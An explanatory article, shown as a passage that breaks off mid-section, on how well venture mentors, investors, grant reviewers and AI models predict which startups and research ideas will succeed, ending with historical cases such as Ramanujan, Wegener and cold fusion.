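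The mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer websites or business software. The link was strongest for ventures based on academic research or with a patent application. A plausible reason is that an experienced reader can partly judge from a summary whether a medical device meets a known need, while the success of a consumer website such as Airbnb depends on whether the public wants to use it.

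Most of this predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience of the venture's industry, who far outnumbered the mentors with more experience. Scott and colleagues suggest that the mentors did well because the service combined many varied opinions, so their result does not show that a single expert could do the same.

Industry cannot explain everything, because the Chicago firm invested largely in software and consumer companies and still chose better than chance. The firm investigated companies in depth before investing, while the MIT mentors saw only a summary of each.

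### AI models and anonymous founders

Chen, Ternasky and colleagues created VCBench to test whether AI models can pick successful founders. It contains profiles of 9,000 people, most of whom founded American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies, as well as the new company's industry, but does not describe its idea.

An AI model that can identify a founder can repeat the known outcome instead of predicting it. To prevent this, the researchers removed names, employers, places and dates, replaced universities with their rankings and grouped industries into 61 categories. They tested whether two AI models could identify 300 of the successful founders. A model with web search identified 77 percent from the original profiles and 15 percent from the anonymous ones. A model without web search identified 17 percent and 1.3 percent,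 respectively.

When the researchers hid only the founders' names, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a precision of 46 percent, compared with 29 percent on the anonymous profiles. They suspect the precision was higher mainly because the model recognized some founders. Even with anonymous profiles, a model may draw on training data about which industries boomed after 2010, which investors at the time could not have known.

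The researchers also made successful founders 9 percent of the profiles, far more than the 1.9 percent an investor would meet, because a test with the realistic share would contain too few successes to give stable results. This makes every model's precision look higher than it would be in practice. The table shows four of the nine models tested, with the precision each would have at the 1.9 percent rate if its likelihood ratio stayed the same.

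| Model | Precision on VCBench | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 1.9% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 3% | 14.6 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 4% | 11.7 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 16% | 4.2 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 69% | 1.5 | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision, but it picked only about 42 of the 9,000 founders, and 24 of those it picked succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash found most of the successful founders by picking about half of all the founders. At the real base rate, a model would need a likelihood ratio of 52 for its picks to be more likely than not to succeed, and no model came close to that.

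Chen, Ternasky and colleagues conclude that several models outperform leading venture firms. GPT-4o's likelihood ratio is a little higher than the leading firms' ratio of about 3. But as the researchers acknowledge, investors do not choose from the same pool as the models. A model can pick any founder on the list, while an investor has to hear about the company and persuade the founder to accept the money. The models also benefit from any information in their training data about the years after 2010.

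The researchers have a commercial connection to the subject, since one of the two corresponding authors, Yigit Ihlamur, works at the venture firm Vela Partners. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026), by a different Ihlamur, Yagiz Ihlamur of Amazon, reports that the top entry on VCBench's public leaderboard in spring 2026 came from Vela Research. It scored 36.6 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight, compared with 25.1 percent for GPT-4o, the best of the original nine models. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports that language models still dominated the leaderboard in May. The original nine are now far behind the best models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current AI can do.

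### What a career history leaves out

Better models may not help much if the profiles lack the necessary information. Ihlamur tested this by building a conventional statistical model from 28 features of the profiles, such as a founder's seniority and the size of previous employers. The most useful sign was an earlier *exit*, meaning the founder had already sold a company or taken one public. In the data used to build the model, 22.8 percent of founders with one earlier exit succeeded, compared with 8.5 percent of those with none. One earlier exit has a likelihood ratio of about 3, which makes it roughly as strong a sign as backing from a leading venture firm.

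But most successful founders had no earlier exit. Ihlamur set aside 900 profiles for testing, and 68 of the 81 successful founders among them (84 percent) had none. Ihlamur calls these founders "statistically indistinguishable from failures" on every measure in the data. The 84 percent figure comes from a small group and may be too low. Ihlamur's figures for the larger group used to build the model imply that the share was about 92 percent.

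The model found 73 of the 405 successful founders in a set of 4,500 new profiles and wrongly picked 151 others. Adding features that a language model had extracted from written versions of the profiles did not improve the predictions, because those versions contained the same information. Ihlamur concludes that the data limit the model's accuracy and that better predictions would require facts about the idea, the team or the market.

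Ihlamur's model did not extract everything useful from the profiles, since other entries on the leaderboard had already scored higher. Ihlamur also cautions that the result may not apply to other sets of founders, and that biographies or pitches written by people might contain information that VCBench lacks. Still, an investor who backed only founders with an earlier exit would miss nearly all of the successful ones.

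### Investors who succeed repeatedly

If picking companies takes skill, investors who have done well should tend to do well again. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) traced the careers of 16,425 American venture investors who had made at least one investment. They counted an investment as successful if the company went public, reached a valuation of $1 billion or sold for at least five times the money it had raised. Only 38 percent ever had a success, and the top 5 percent of investors accounted for about 90 percent of all profits.

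With returns this skewed, such concentration could be largely luck. Repeated success is better evidence of skill. Investments by people with one earlier success were 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than investments by people with none. For people with at least five, the difference was 6.7 points. That is substantial, since only about 14 percent of all investments succeeded, but most investments by people with many earlier successes still fail.

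Successful investors may also get better opportunities. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investors who barely made the Midas List, Forbes magazine's annual list of 100 top venture investors, with others who barely missed it. Over the next few years, those on the list had about 0.13 more successful investments each. The gain came from new investments, while companies they had already backed did no better than before. The most likely explanation is that founders of promising companies preferred a famous investor. The estimate depends on a reconstruction of Forbes's method that correctly predicted who was on the list only about 60 percent of the time, so some of the investors counted as barely missing the list may not have been close to making it. But if fame brings better deals, an investor's later successes, like a founder's, are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

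### When funding causes success

Investors can also improve their own records by helping the companies they choose. Kerr and colleagues compared startups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar startups that did not. By 2007, 75 percent of the venture-backed startups had closed, compared with 66 percent of the others. But total employment in the venture-backed group had grown to 3.6 times its starting level, while employment in the other group had fallen to two thirds of its starting level. Kerr and colleagues note that they cannot tell how much of this growth came from choosing better companies and how much from the money.

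The same problem affects the 5.6 percent success rate of leading venture firms. The firms' money, advice and reputation probably help some companies succeed, so the likelihood ratio of 3 may overstate how well they pick. Jackson and Strebulaev also say they cannot separate an investor's skill at choosing companies from the help the investor gives those companies afterward.

Jang and Kaplan have better grounds for crediting the Chicago firm with skill at choosing companies. It typically invested only $35,000 to $375,000 at first and did not focus on helping run the companies. Many of the companies it scored but rejected found venture capital elsewhere, yet they were less than half as likely as the funded companies to raise over $10 million. These rejected companies also did better than those the firm never scored, although it funded neither group. But the firm's scrutiny could itself have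 helped them, since Jang and Kaplan cite a British study in which startups did better after an investor examined them closely, even without receiving its money.

The Nigerian competition provides the clearest evidence, because the organizers gave 720 of the grants to randomly chosen semifinalists. McKenzie and Sansone report that winning a grant at random made people with new ideas more likely to start a business, helped existing businesses survive, and increased sales, profits and employment. Three years after applying, 93.6 percent of all winners were running a business, compared with 58.4 percent of the other applicants in the study. The judges' scores did not predict which businesses would survive, but anyone who saw only those two percentages might have concluded that the judges were very good at picking entrepreneurs.

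## How well experts and AI models pick research

Funders award most public research money through *peer review*, in which other scientists score proposals and the funder supports those with the best scores. These reviewers usually know their subject better than the judges of a business plan competition know each applicant's trade. Funders keep the scores, so researchers can check whether reviewers agree and whether their scores predict results. Agreement is easier to measure, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

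### Agreement between reviewers

The largest recent study of agreement is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?* They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). To measure reliability, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation*:

reliability = variance between applications / total variance in scores.

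Reliability runs from 0, where scores reflect only who did the reviewing and under what circumstances, to 1, where all reviewers give the same application the same score. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder, so less than a third of the variation in individual scores came from differences between applications.

Averaging several reviews raises reliability because the reviewers' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of

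*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The four funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Researchers conventionally call 0.75 "good". To reach it, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, which funds health projects, would need 14.

If reliability is 0.50, we would also expect the average scores of two separate groups of reviewers to have a correlation of 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and a funder supports the top fifth of proposals, the second group would choose only about 44 percent of the proposals that the first group chose, compared with 20 percent if it picked at random. The overlap would be about 53 percent at a reliability of 0.65, and only 60 percent even at 0.75.

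Little of the disagreement comes from some reviewers being stricter than others. Stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1 percent of the variation in how far reviews departed from the average for their application. When the researchers adjusted the scores to remove each reviewer's general strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by about 1.5 percent. Most of it seems to depend on how a particular reviewer responds to a particular application. One reviewer may worry about a weakness that another barely notices, and the same reviewer might give a different score on another day.

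Training reviewers to use the scale in the same way is therefore unlikely to help much. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial at the Foundation Dam, in which some of 42 reviewers, chosen at random, received detailed reports comparing their scores with those of the whole committee. Agreement on scores did not improve.

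Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that subject specialists would agree more than general panel members, but found that the specialists disagreed about 15 percent more. This may be because specialists notice more issues on which informed people differ, or because funders send them the most complicated applications.

Low reliability does not always mean that reviewers disagree widely. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had both the lowest reliability and the smallest average disagreement, because its applications all received fairly similar scores. The same range restriction can make a venture firm's scores look useless. Some disagreement is also valuable, since reviewers with different expertise can catch different flaws.

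Reviewers often meet to discuss proposals and settle on a joint score, which hides their disagreement. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that discussion increases agreement within a panel but reduces agreement between panels, so a unanimous verdict from one panel is weak evidence that another would have agreed.

### Scores and later results

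The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied whether review committees' scores predict results, using 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH committees give proposals percentile scores, and lower is better. Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had, on average, 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents.

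The difference in citations was about 20 percent before the adjustment for applicants' backgrounds, and roughly three quarters of it remained afterward. Favoring famous scientists could explain some of the predictive success, but the reviewers apparently also saw something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds proposals with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. When one grant is picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about 54 percent of the time, barely above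 the 50 percent expected by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly earned more citations than the rest. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

Both findings can be true. Dropping the grants with scores worse than 20 removes many of the large differences that reviewers find easiest to see. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that panels may be able to identify the top 2 percent of proposals and the weak ones, but not to rank those in between. NIH's cutoff usually falls in that middle range, between the top 10 and the top 20 percent.

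Li and Agha estimated average differences between grants with better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues mainly asked how well a score predicts an individual grant's outcome. In the top 20 percent, each additional point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants that scored 5 averaged about 96 more citations than grants that scored 15. But individual grants typically differed from the predicted number by about 600. An agency that awards thousands of grants can benefit from an average gain of 96 citations, but someone comparing two proposals learns very little from their scores.

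Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent and let funders choose among them at random or by their own priorities. Their 54 percent figure may understate what is lost by choosing at random, because it counts every grant with at least 128 citations as an equal success. When a few grants produce most of the value, it matters more whether scores predict those few. Li and Agha found that scores were most strongly related to success at this extreme. A score about 10 points worse went with 22 percent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 percent, and the relation was steepest among the best-scoring proposals.

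### Proposals that nobody followed up

All the grants in both analyses received funding, so neither can show how many excellent proposals NIH rejected. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, describe further problems with using funded grants to test reviewers. NIH staff had particular reasons for choosing the few funded proposals with worse scores, so those proposals are not typical of others with similar scores. Staff also negotiate with applicants to fix problems reviewers found, so the project that goes ahead may be better than the one the reviewers scored. Both practices can make reviewers look less skilled than they are.

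Li and Agha's data show a sign of the first problem. About 1 percent of their grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, the grants with worse scores tended to get more citations. Staff may have picked out proposals that the reviewers had underrated.

Other funders have the same gap in their records. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, had scores for 2,063 applications to one research program but results for only the 227 that were funded. Scores correlated moderately with later citations among those 227, but there is no way to tell from this data how many of the other 1,836 would have succeeded.

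Following up rejected proposals would not fully solve the problem, because rejection itself affects the research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) write in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research they belong to. Those who continue may have less money or change the project.

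Proposals that were funded despite scoring below the usual cutoff are more informative. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes how Park, Lee and Kim compared them with proposals that NIH funded in the normal way. The normally funded proposals did better, but not enormously so, even though they included the top-scoring proposals that reviewers are best at recognizing. So proposals just below the cutoff would probably have done nearly as well as those just above it.

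### Whether reviewers penalize novelty

Scores can predict citations reasonably well on average and still be unfair to unusual ideas. To test this, Boudreau and colleagues helped run a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to review, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

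The researchers measured each proposal's novelty by counting the new pairs among the standard medical keywords that described it. A pair was new if no earlier paper in PubMed, a database of medical research, had combined the two keywords. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower than otherwise similar ones.

Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower, on a 10-point scale, than those whose expertise was farthest from it. The researchers assigned reviewers at random, so the difference must come from the reviewers, not the proposals. Close experts probably notice more flaws. The choice of reviewers therefore matters a great deal. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest experts' scores instead of all their reviewers' scores moved a proposal by 32 places on average.

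The evidence on novelty is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the proposals' subjects, formats and authors, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas have worse prospects on average. If most departures from established knowledge fail, a low score may be an accurate forecast, but it can still lead to a bad decision when a few successes produce most of the returns.

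Reviewers seem to concentrate on what could go wrong. In an experiment with mock evaluations, Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses written by AI models. When they judged which hypotheses they would pursue, the perceived chance that a hypothesis was right counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. Novelty still counted in a hypothesis's favor, so these scientists did not dislike new ideas as such.

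Evidence from funding decisions is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites studies that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council, and lower ratings and fewer awards for scientists who do novel work in a Swiss program. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, which had rare data on rejected as well as funded proposals, found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and whether a Danish foundation funded it. This shows only that the foundation did not favor novelty, though the paper presents it as support for the view that funders prefer conventional ideas.

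*Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 scientific journals and rejected the common view that reviewers are biased against novelty. It suggests that case studies have misled people by focusing on new ideas that reviewers failed to appreciate. Collections of famous rejections, like Airbnb's, have the same fault. But journals judge finished papers, and many novel projects fail before anyone writes them up. Journal reviewers could therefore welcome novelty while grant reviewers, who have to consider the failures too, avoid it.

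AI writing tools may be making successful proposals more conventional. Northwestern University's *chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) describes research led by Dashun Wang and Yifan Qian on proposals to NIH. Proposals whose wording showed more traces of AI help had a success rate four percentage points higher and were often similar to ones that NIH had funded before. They may have succeeded because of that resemblance or because they were better written.

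The research review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* calls peer review "probably anti-innovation". That seems fair for very novel proposals, but nobody has shown how many of them would have succeeded.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

A grant's results depend on the researchers and their funding as well as on the idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closer to testing the ideas themselves. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a project on language models from that person's preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, could not change its main method, and wrote a short paper about the results.

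Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas on paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. All the scores below are out of 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
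| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterward. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more. People spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours compared with 113), which may explain a little of the drop, but reviewers judged the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and equally good in their code.

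Newer AI models may have better ideas, so the comparison between AI and human authors may no longer hold. The difficulty of judging an idea from its description will probably last longer. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between an idea's scores before and after the experiments. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before the experiments even tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

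### Training AI models to predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked which of two ideas would work better. They took pairs of methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and removed the results. They counted a method as better if it had won on more of the standard tests, or *benchmarks*, in the paper.

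The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. Every pair in the final test included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the search covered only papers from before that date. They also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

A majority of the experts picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 percent), no better than guessing. The trained model was right in 29 pairs (64.4 percent). When the researchers counted only the best expert on each topic, the experts' accuracy rose to 60 percent, but this figure is too high because the researchers chose those experts by their results on the same pairs.

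Random guessing would get 29 or more of the 45 pairs right about 4 percent of the time, and with so few pairs, the size of the model's lead is very uncertain. The model was also right on 77 percent of the 1,585 pairs in a larger test, which is much stronger evidence that it can predict results, but the experts did not take that test. On 33 pairs with unpublished ideas, the model scored 63.6 percent, so it may be useful for new ideas, but random guessing would do as well about 8 percent of the time.

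Agreement among the experts was not a sign of accuracy. Experts agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a major AI conference. But five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69 percent of the time, because each person's toss counts toward the majority.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report the latest figures in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. They showed the model each test pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent, but one that consistently favored one idea for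 an irrelevant reason could score 50 percent.

| Test | Trained Qwen3-8B | GPT-5, without special training |
|---|---|---|
| All 869 pairs about language | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| The 494 pairs with the closest results | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech and chemistry | 45.7% | 46.0% |

Before training, the small model scored only 20 percent on the language pairs, so training helped greatly there, but it gave the model no advantage over GPT-5 in other fields. Other trained versions scored at most 49 percent on those fields. One of them scored 67 percent on pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues, so some of its training carried over. GPT-5 is no longer among the best models.

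The model's high score on language pairs may partly reflect hindsight. Its training ideas came from the same years as those in the main test, so it could have learned which kinds of methods were doing well at the time, which someone judging an idea when it was new would not have known. The pairs from other fields were newer, with results from 2024 or later, so the drop in accuracy may come from the change of period as well as the change of subject.

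A correct choice does not prove that the model had a good reason for it. Mule and colleagues trained some versions to explain their answers. One version's explanations shrank to superficial claims, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

### What benchmark wins leave out

Predicting which method will score higher on a benchmark could save researchers a lot of time, especially when AI systems produce hundreds of ideas, too many to test. But a funder also has to decide whether a result would be worth having. Benchmark comparisons don't measure this, so a method can win by slightly improving an unimportant score, and an attempt at an important problem loses if a rival does a little better.

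Predicting what other researchers will study does not show which ideas are important. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose five ideas at a time and checked them against papers from roughly the next four months. With the most successful method, a small, older model produced at least one match in 95 percent of 624 rounds. However, its forecasts were broader than those of the stronger GPT-4.1, and broad forecasts are easier to match. A match also shows only that a topic became popular, and an unmatched idea may still turn up years later.

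Studies of peer review can also miss benefits that take a long time to appear. Li and Agha counted only papers that appeared within five years of a grant. By a similar standard, Georgi Georgiev's 2003 attempt on the Busy Beaver problem would have counted as a failure, although one of his techniques later helped to solve it. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite European research on mRNA vaccines for cancer, which scientists quickly adapted when COVID-19 appeared. They note that nobody has a well-tested way to measure such long-term benefits.

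The hardest ideas to score are those that change what counts as success. People who build a benchmark assume they already know what they want to measure, but a valuable paper may show that a popular test measures the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues excluded papers that aimed at "rethinking" or "understanding" a subject, because such papers did not offer competing methods with scores to compare. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a funder cannot infer from the model's 77 percent accuracy how well it would judge a proposal to replace the tests.

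## Signs that separate informed dissent from self-deception

Reviewers' scores and AI predictions leave most of the unusual proposals in doubt, so funders also look at how applicants argue and behave. They may favor a founder who never wavers or distrust a physicist without a degree. Such a sign is evidence that someone is right only if it is more common among people who are right than among people who are wrong. If 80 percent of each group is highly confident, confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and evaluators should ignore it.

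Researchers have measured few of these ratios for unusual ideas. For most signs, we can only ask how easily a mistaken person could show them too.

### Confidence, persistence and credentials

The science writer Margaret Wertheim once attended a meeting of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, a group for people who develop their own theories of physics outside universities. Every speaker claimed to have the answer to everything, and she compared it to "watching thirty Jesus Christs", according to Scientific American. If thirty people hold incompatible theories of everything, at least 29 of them are wrong, and you can't tell from their confidence which one, if any, is right. The founders in Cassar and Craig's survey were confident too, giving their businesses a 77 percent chance of success on average, and all of them later gave up.

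Confidence seems more meaningful in stories about people who turned out to be right. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent years at the University of Pennsylvania working on messenger RNA, research that later helped make COVID-19 vaccines possible. The university repeatedly demoted her because she wasn't bringing in enough money. According to Nautilus (2024), when she left, she told her bosses to preserve her lab as a museum because her work would make her famous. She shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. A scientist with a worthless idea could have said the same thing, but nobody would repeat it now.

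Persistence has a similar problem. In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund research on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, and the reviewers thought it had almost no chance of working. The Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* (2023) recounts that he got money for other work in the same application and put almost all his effort into the gene project anyway. The reviewers of his 1984 application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi, who later won a Nobel Prize, has said that failure would have abruptly ended his NIH funding.

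Almost everyone who wins a prize for an idea that others resisted for decades must have persisted, since those who quit rarely win. To calculate the likelihood ratio for persistence, we also need to know what share of people with bad ideas persist, as Linus Pauling did when he promoted vitamin C until the end of his life. If 60 percent do, the ratio is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Credentials are probably a better sign. Trained people know more of the facts that a new idea has to fit, and a founder's earlier exit has a likelihood ratio of about 3. An evaluator who can't check an idea may have little else to go on. John Horgan writes in Scientific American that he didn't have the time or ability to find the flaws in theories strangers mailed him, so he relied on experts at well-known institutions. But a credential is evidence of ability in a particular field, which for Pauling was chemistry.

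### Rejection by experts

Some people treat rejection as a good sign, because experts have rejected so much work that later proved important. Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, collected scientists' own accounts of such cases. Journal editors or referees had resisted the work of 24 future Nobel laureates, and the wider scientific community had been skeptical of the work of 19. The Good Science Project has a similar list of grant applications, including those for Karikó's work, for early research that led to manufactured human insulin, and for Leroy Hood's automated DNA sequencer, which by Hood's account got some of the worst scores the NIH had ever given.

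A likelihood ratio requires both the share of future breakthroughs that experts reject and the share of all other work that they reject. These lists supply neither. More than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in science by 2008, so the 24 laureates are less than 5 percent of them. The true share of laureates who faced rejection could be much higher, because Campanario did not search systematically and many laureates may never have written about their rejections. The second share is missing because lists of successes contain no failed ideas.

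Suppose a leading journal rejects half of all papers that report Nobel-class discoveries and 90 percent of other papers. The likelihood ratio for rejection is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so a rejection should make us think a paper is less likely to be great, even though the journal rejects half of the great ones. If the journal rejected every great paper, the ratio would still be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Because experts reject most of what they see, rejection can never be strong evidence for an idea. Lists of great discoveries that were first rejected do show that rejection is not conclusive evidence against an idea.

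The reasons for a rejection are more informative than the rejection itself. In 1937, Nature turned down Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, which is central to how cells get energy, because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. That reason was unrelated to whether Krebs was right. Referees turned down a paper by Baruch Blumberg on the cause of hepatitis because it proposed yet another "candidate virus" when there were already many. Their doubt was reasonable given the base rate, but Blumberg turned out to be right. Campanario also accepts that some rejections were justified. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, for which Laughlin later shared a Nobel Prize. When a journal told Macfarlane Burnet that his paper on antibodies lacked experimental support, he collected more data.

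The Good Science Project suggests that researchers collect rejected proposals that later succeeded and compare them with similar ones considered at about the same time, to find out which signs would have helped. The comparison group would need to include rejected proposals that failed, which nobody has an incentive to remember.

### Signs that are harder to fake

An evaluator can ask someone to state the best case against their idea and then answer it. People who have never learned a field usually can't state that case, and people who are deceiving themselves tend to avoid it. This makes the request a good way to tell informed dissenters from uninformed ones, but it is less useful for judging whether an idea is true, because a clever advocate can find an answer to almost any objection.

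A new idea also has to account for the evidence that made the old one convincing. General relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory when gravity is weak and objects move slowly, which explains why Newton's theory had worked so well for two centuries. Someone who claims that Einstein was wrong needs a similar explanation for the many experiments that came out as Einstein predicted. In business, someone with a new idea needs to explain why nobody has already done it, and "the parts became cheap last year" is a much better explanation than the stupidity of everyone else in the industry.

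Predictions are valuable when they could fail. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian amount, so astronomers who measured the bending during a 1919 eclipse could have found that Einstein was wrong. Scientific American describes a less useful experiment by Jim Carter, a trailer park owner and inventor who thinks that spring-shaped objects called circlons explain all of physics. Carter built a device from trash cans, rubber sheets and a smoke machine, and it blew smoke rings. This was not evidence for circlons, because ordinary physics predicts the smoke rings too.

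Making risky predictions is only a modest sign of informed dissent, since deluded people make them too. Most of the evidence comes from whether the predictions turn out to be right, which may take years to learn. Partial results are more useful to a funder because other people can check them immediately. For example, a founder might have ten paying customers, or a mathematician might have proved a simpler version of the theorem.

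People whose beliefs respond to evidence should also sometimes change course. Howell (2016), in *Learning and Success in Entrepreneurship*, used data from nearly 100 competitions for new ventures and found that ventures whose scores or ranks improved were more likely to succeed. Howell treats improvement as a measure of learning, though some of it may come from better presentation or more generous judges. Negative feedback also made founders more likely to abandon their ventures, which probably saved many founders years of work but could have ended a few good companies. People can also change course too readily. Someone who adjusts a theory after every failed test, so that no result ever counts against it, learns little from the tests.

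These signs tend to appear together, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. Suppose one unusual idea in 1,000 is right, and the author of a particular idea shows three signs, each with a ratio of 5. If the signs are independent, their combined ratio is 125 and the idea has an 11 percent chance of being right. If all three only reflect a good education in the subject, the combined ratio is not much more than 5 and the chance is about half a percent.

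### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a 25-year-old accounts clerk in Madras who had no degree. The letter contained about a hundred results, almost all without proofs. Ramanujan had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, and neither had helped him.

M. J. M. Hill of University College London had given Ramanujan's work more attention. He saw some ability in it, but concluded from the claim that 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12 that Ramanujan did not understand infinite series. His inference was reasonable, because the equation is false in the usual sense of "sum". Mathematicians have another sense in which it is correct, but Ramanujan had not explained which he was using. Ramanujan later joked to Hardy that the claim would get him sent to a lunatic asylum.

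Hardy had partial results to check. He recognized some of the formulas as known theorems, which Ramanujan had apparently rediscovered alone. He proved others, with more trouble than he expected. He couldn't prove a few, but thought they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan could have copied or guessed one correct formula, but dozens of difficult ones were very strong evidence of great ability, because hardly anyone without it could produce them.

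Several signs were still misleading. Ramanujan gave few proofs, did not know some of the standard methods of his subject and made a false claim about a formula for counting prime numbers. An evaluator who stopped at the first definite error would have dismissed him as a crank. Baker and Hobson could probably have made the same checks as Hardy, depending on what Ramanujan sent them, but the checks would have taken hours, and most letters of this kind don't deserve that much time.

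### Wegener's drifting continents

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He knew the rival explanation well. Geologists had found the same fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and many thought animals had crossed on land bridges that later sank. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so a land bridge could not simply sink into it. He also matched rock formations across the ocean and pointed to traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot.

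Wegener's critics also had good objections. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also predicted that surveyors would find Greenland moving away from Europe, a claim that could have failed. Measurements seemed to confirm it, but errors in them put the rate at tens of meters a year, when the real rate is about two centimeters.

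The signs were therefore misleading both for and against Wegener. An evaluator in the 1920s who required a plausible cause would have dismissed his idea, which was largely right, while one impressed by the Greenland measurements would have accepted it for a bad reason. The evidence then available made it reasonable to think that he had found a real pattern but had not explained it. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after new evidence from the ocean floor.

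### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reported more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Both had excellent reputations, and Fleischmann was a fellow of Britain's Royal Society. Someone who judged by credentials and confidence would have found them more credible than Ramanujan.

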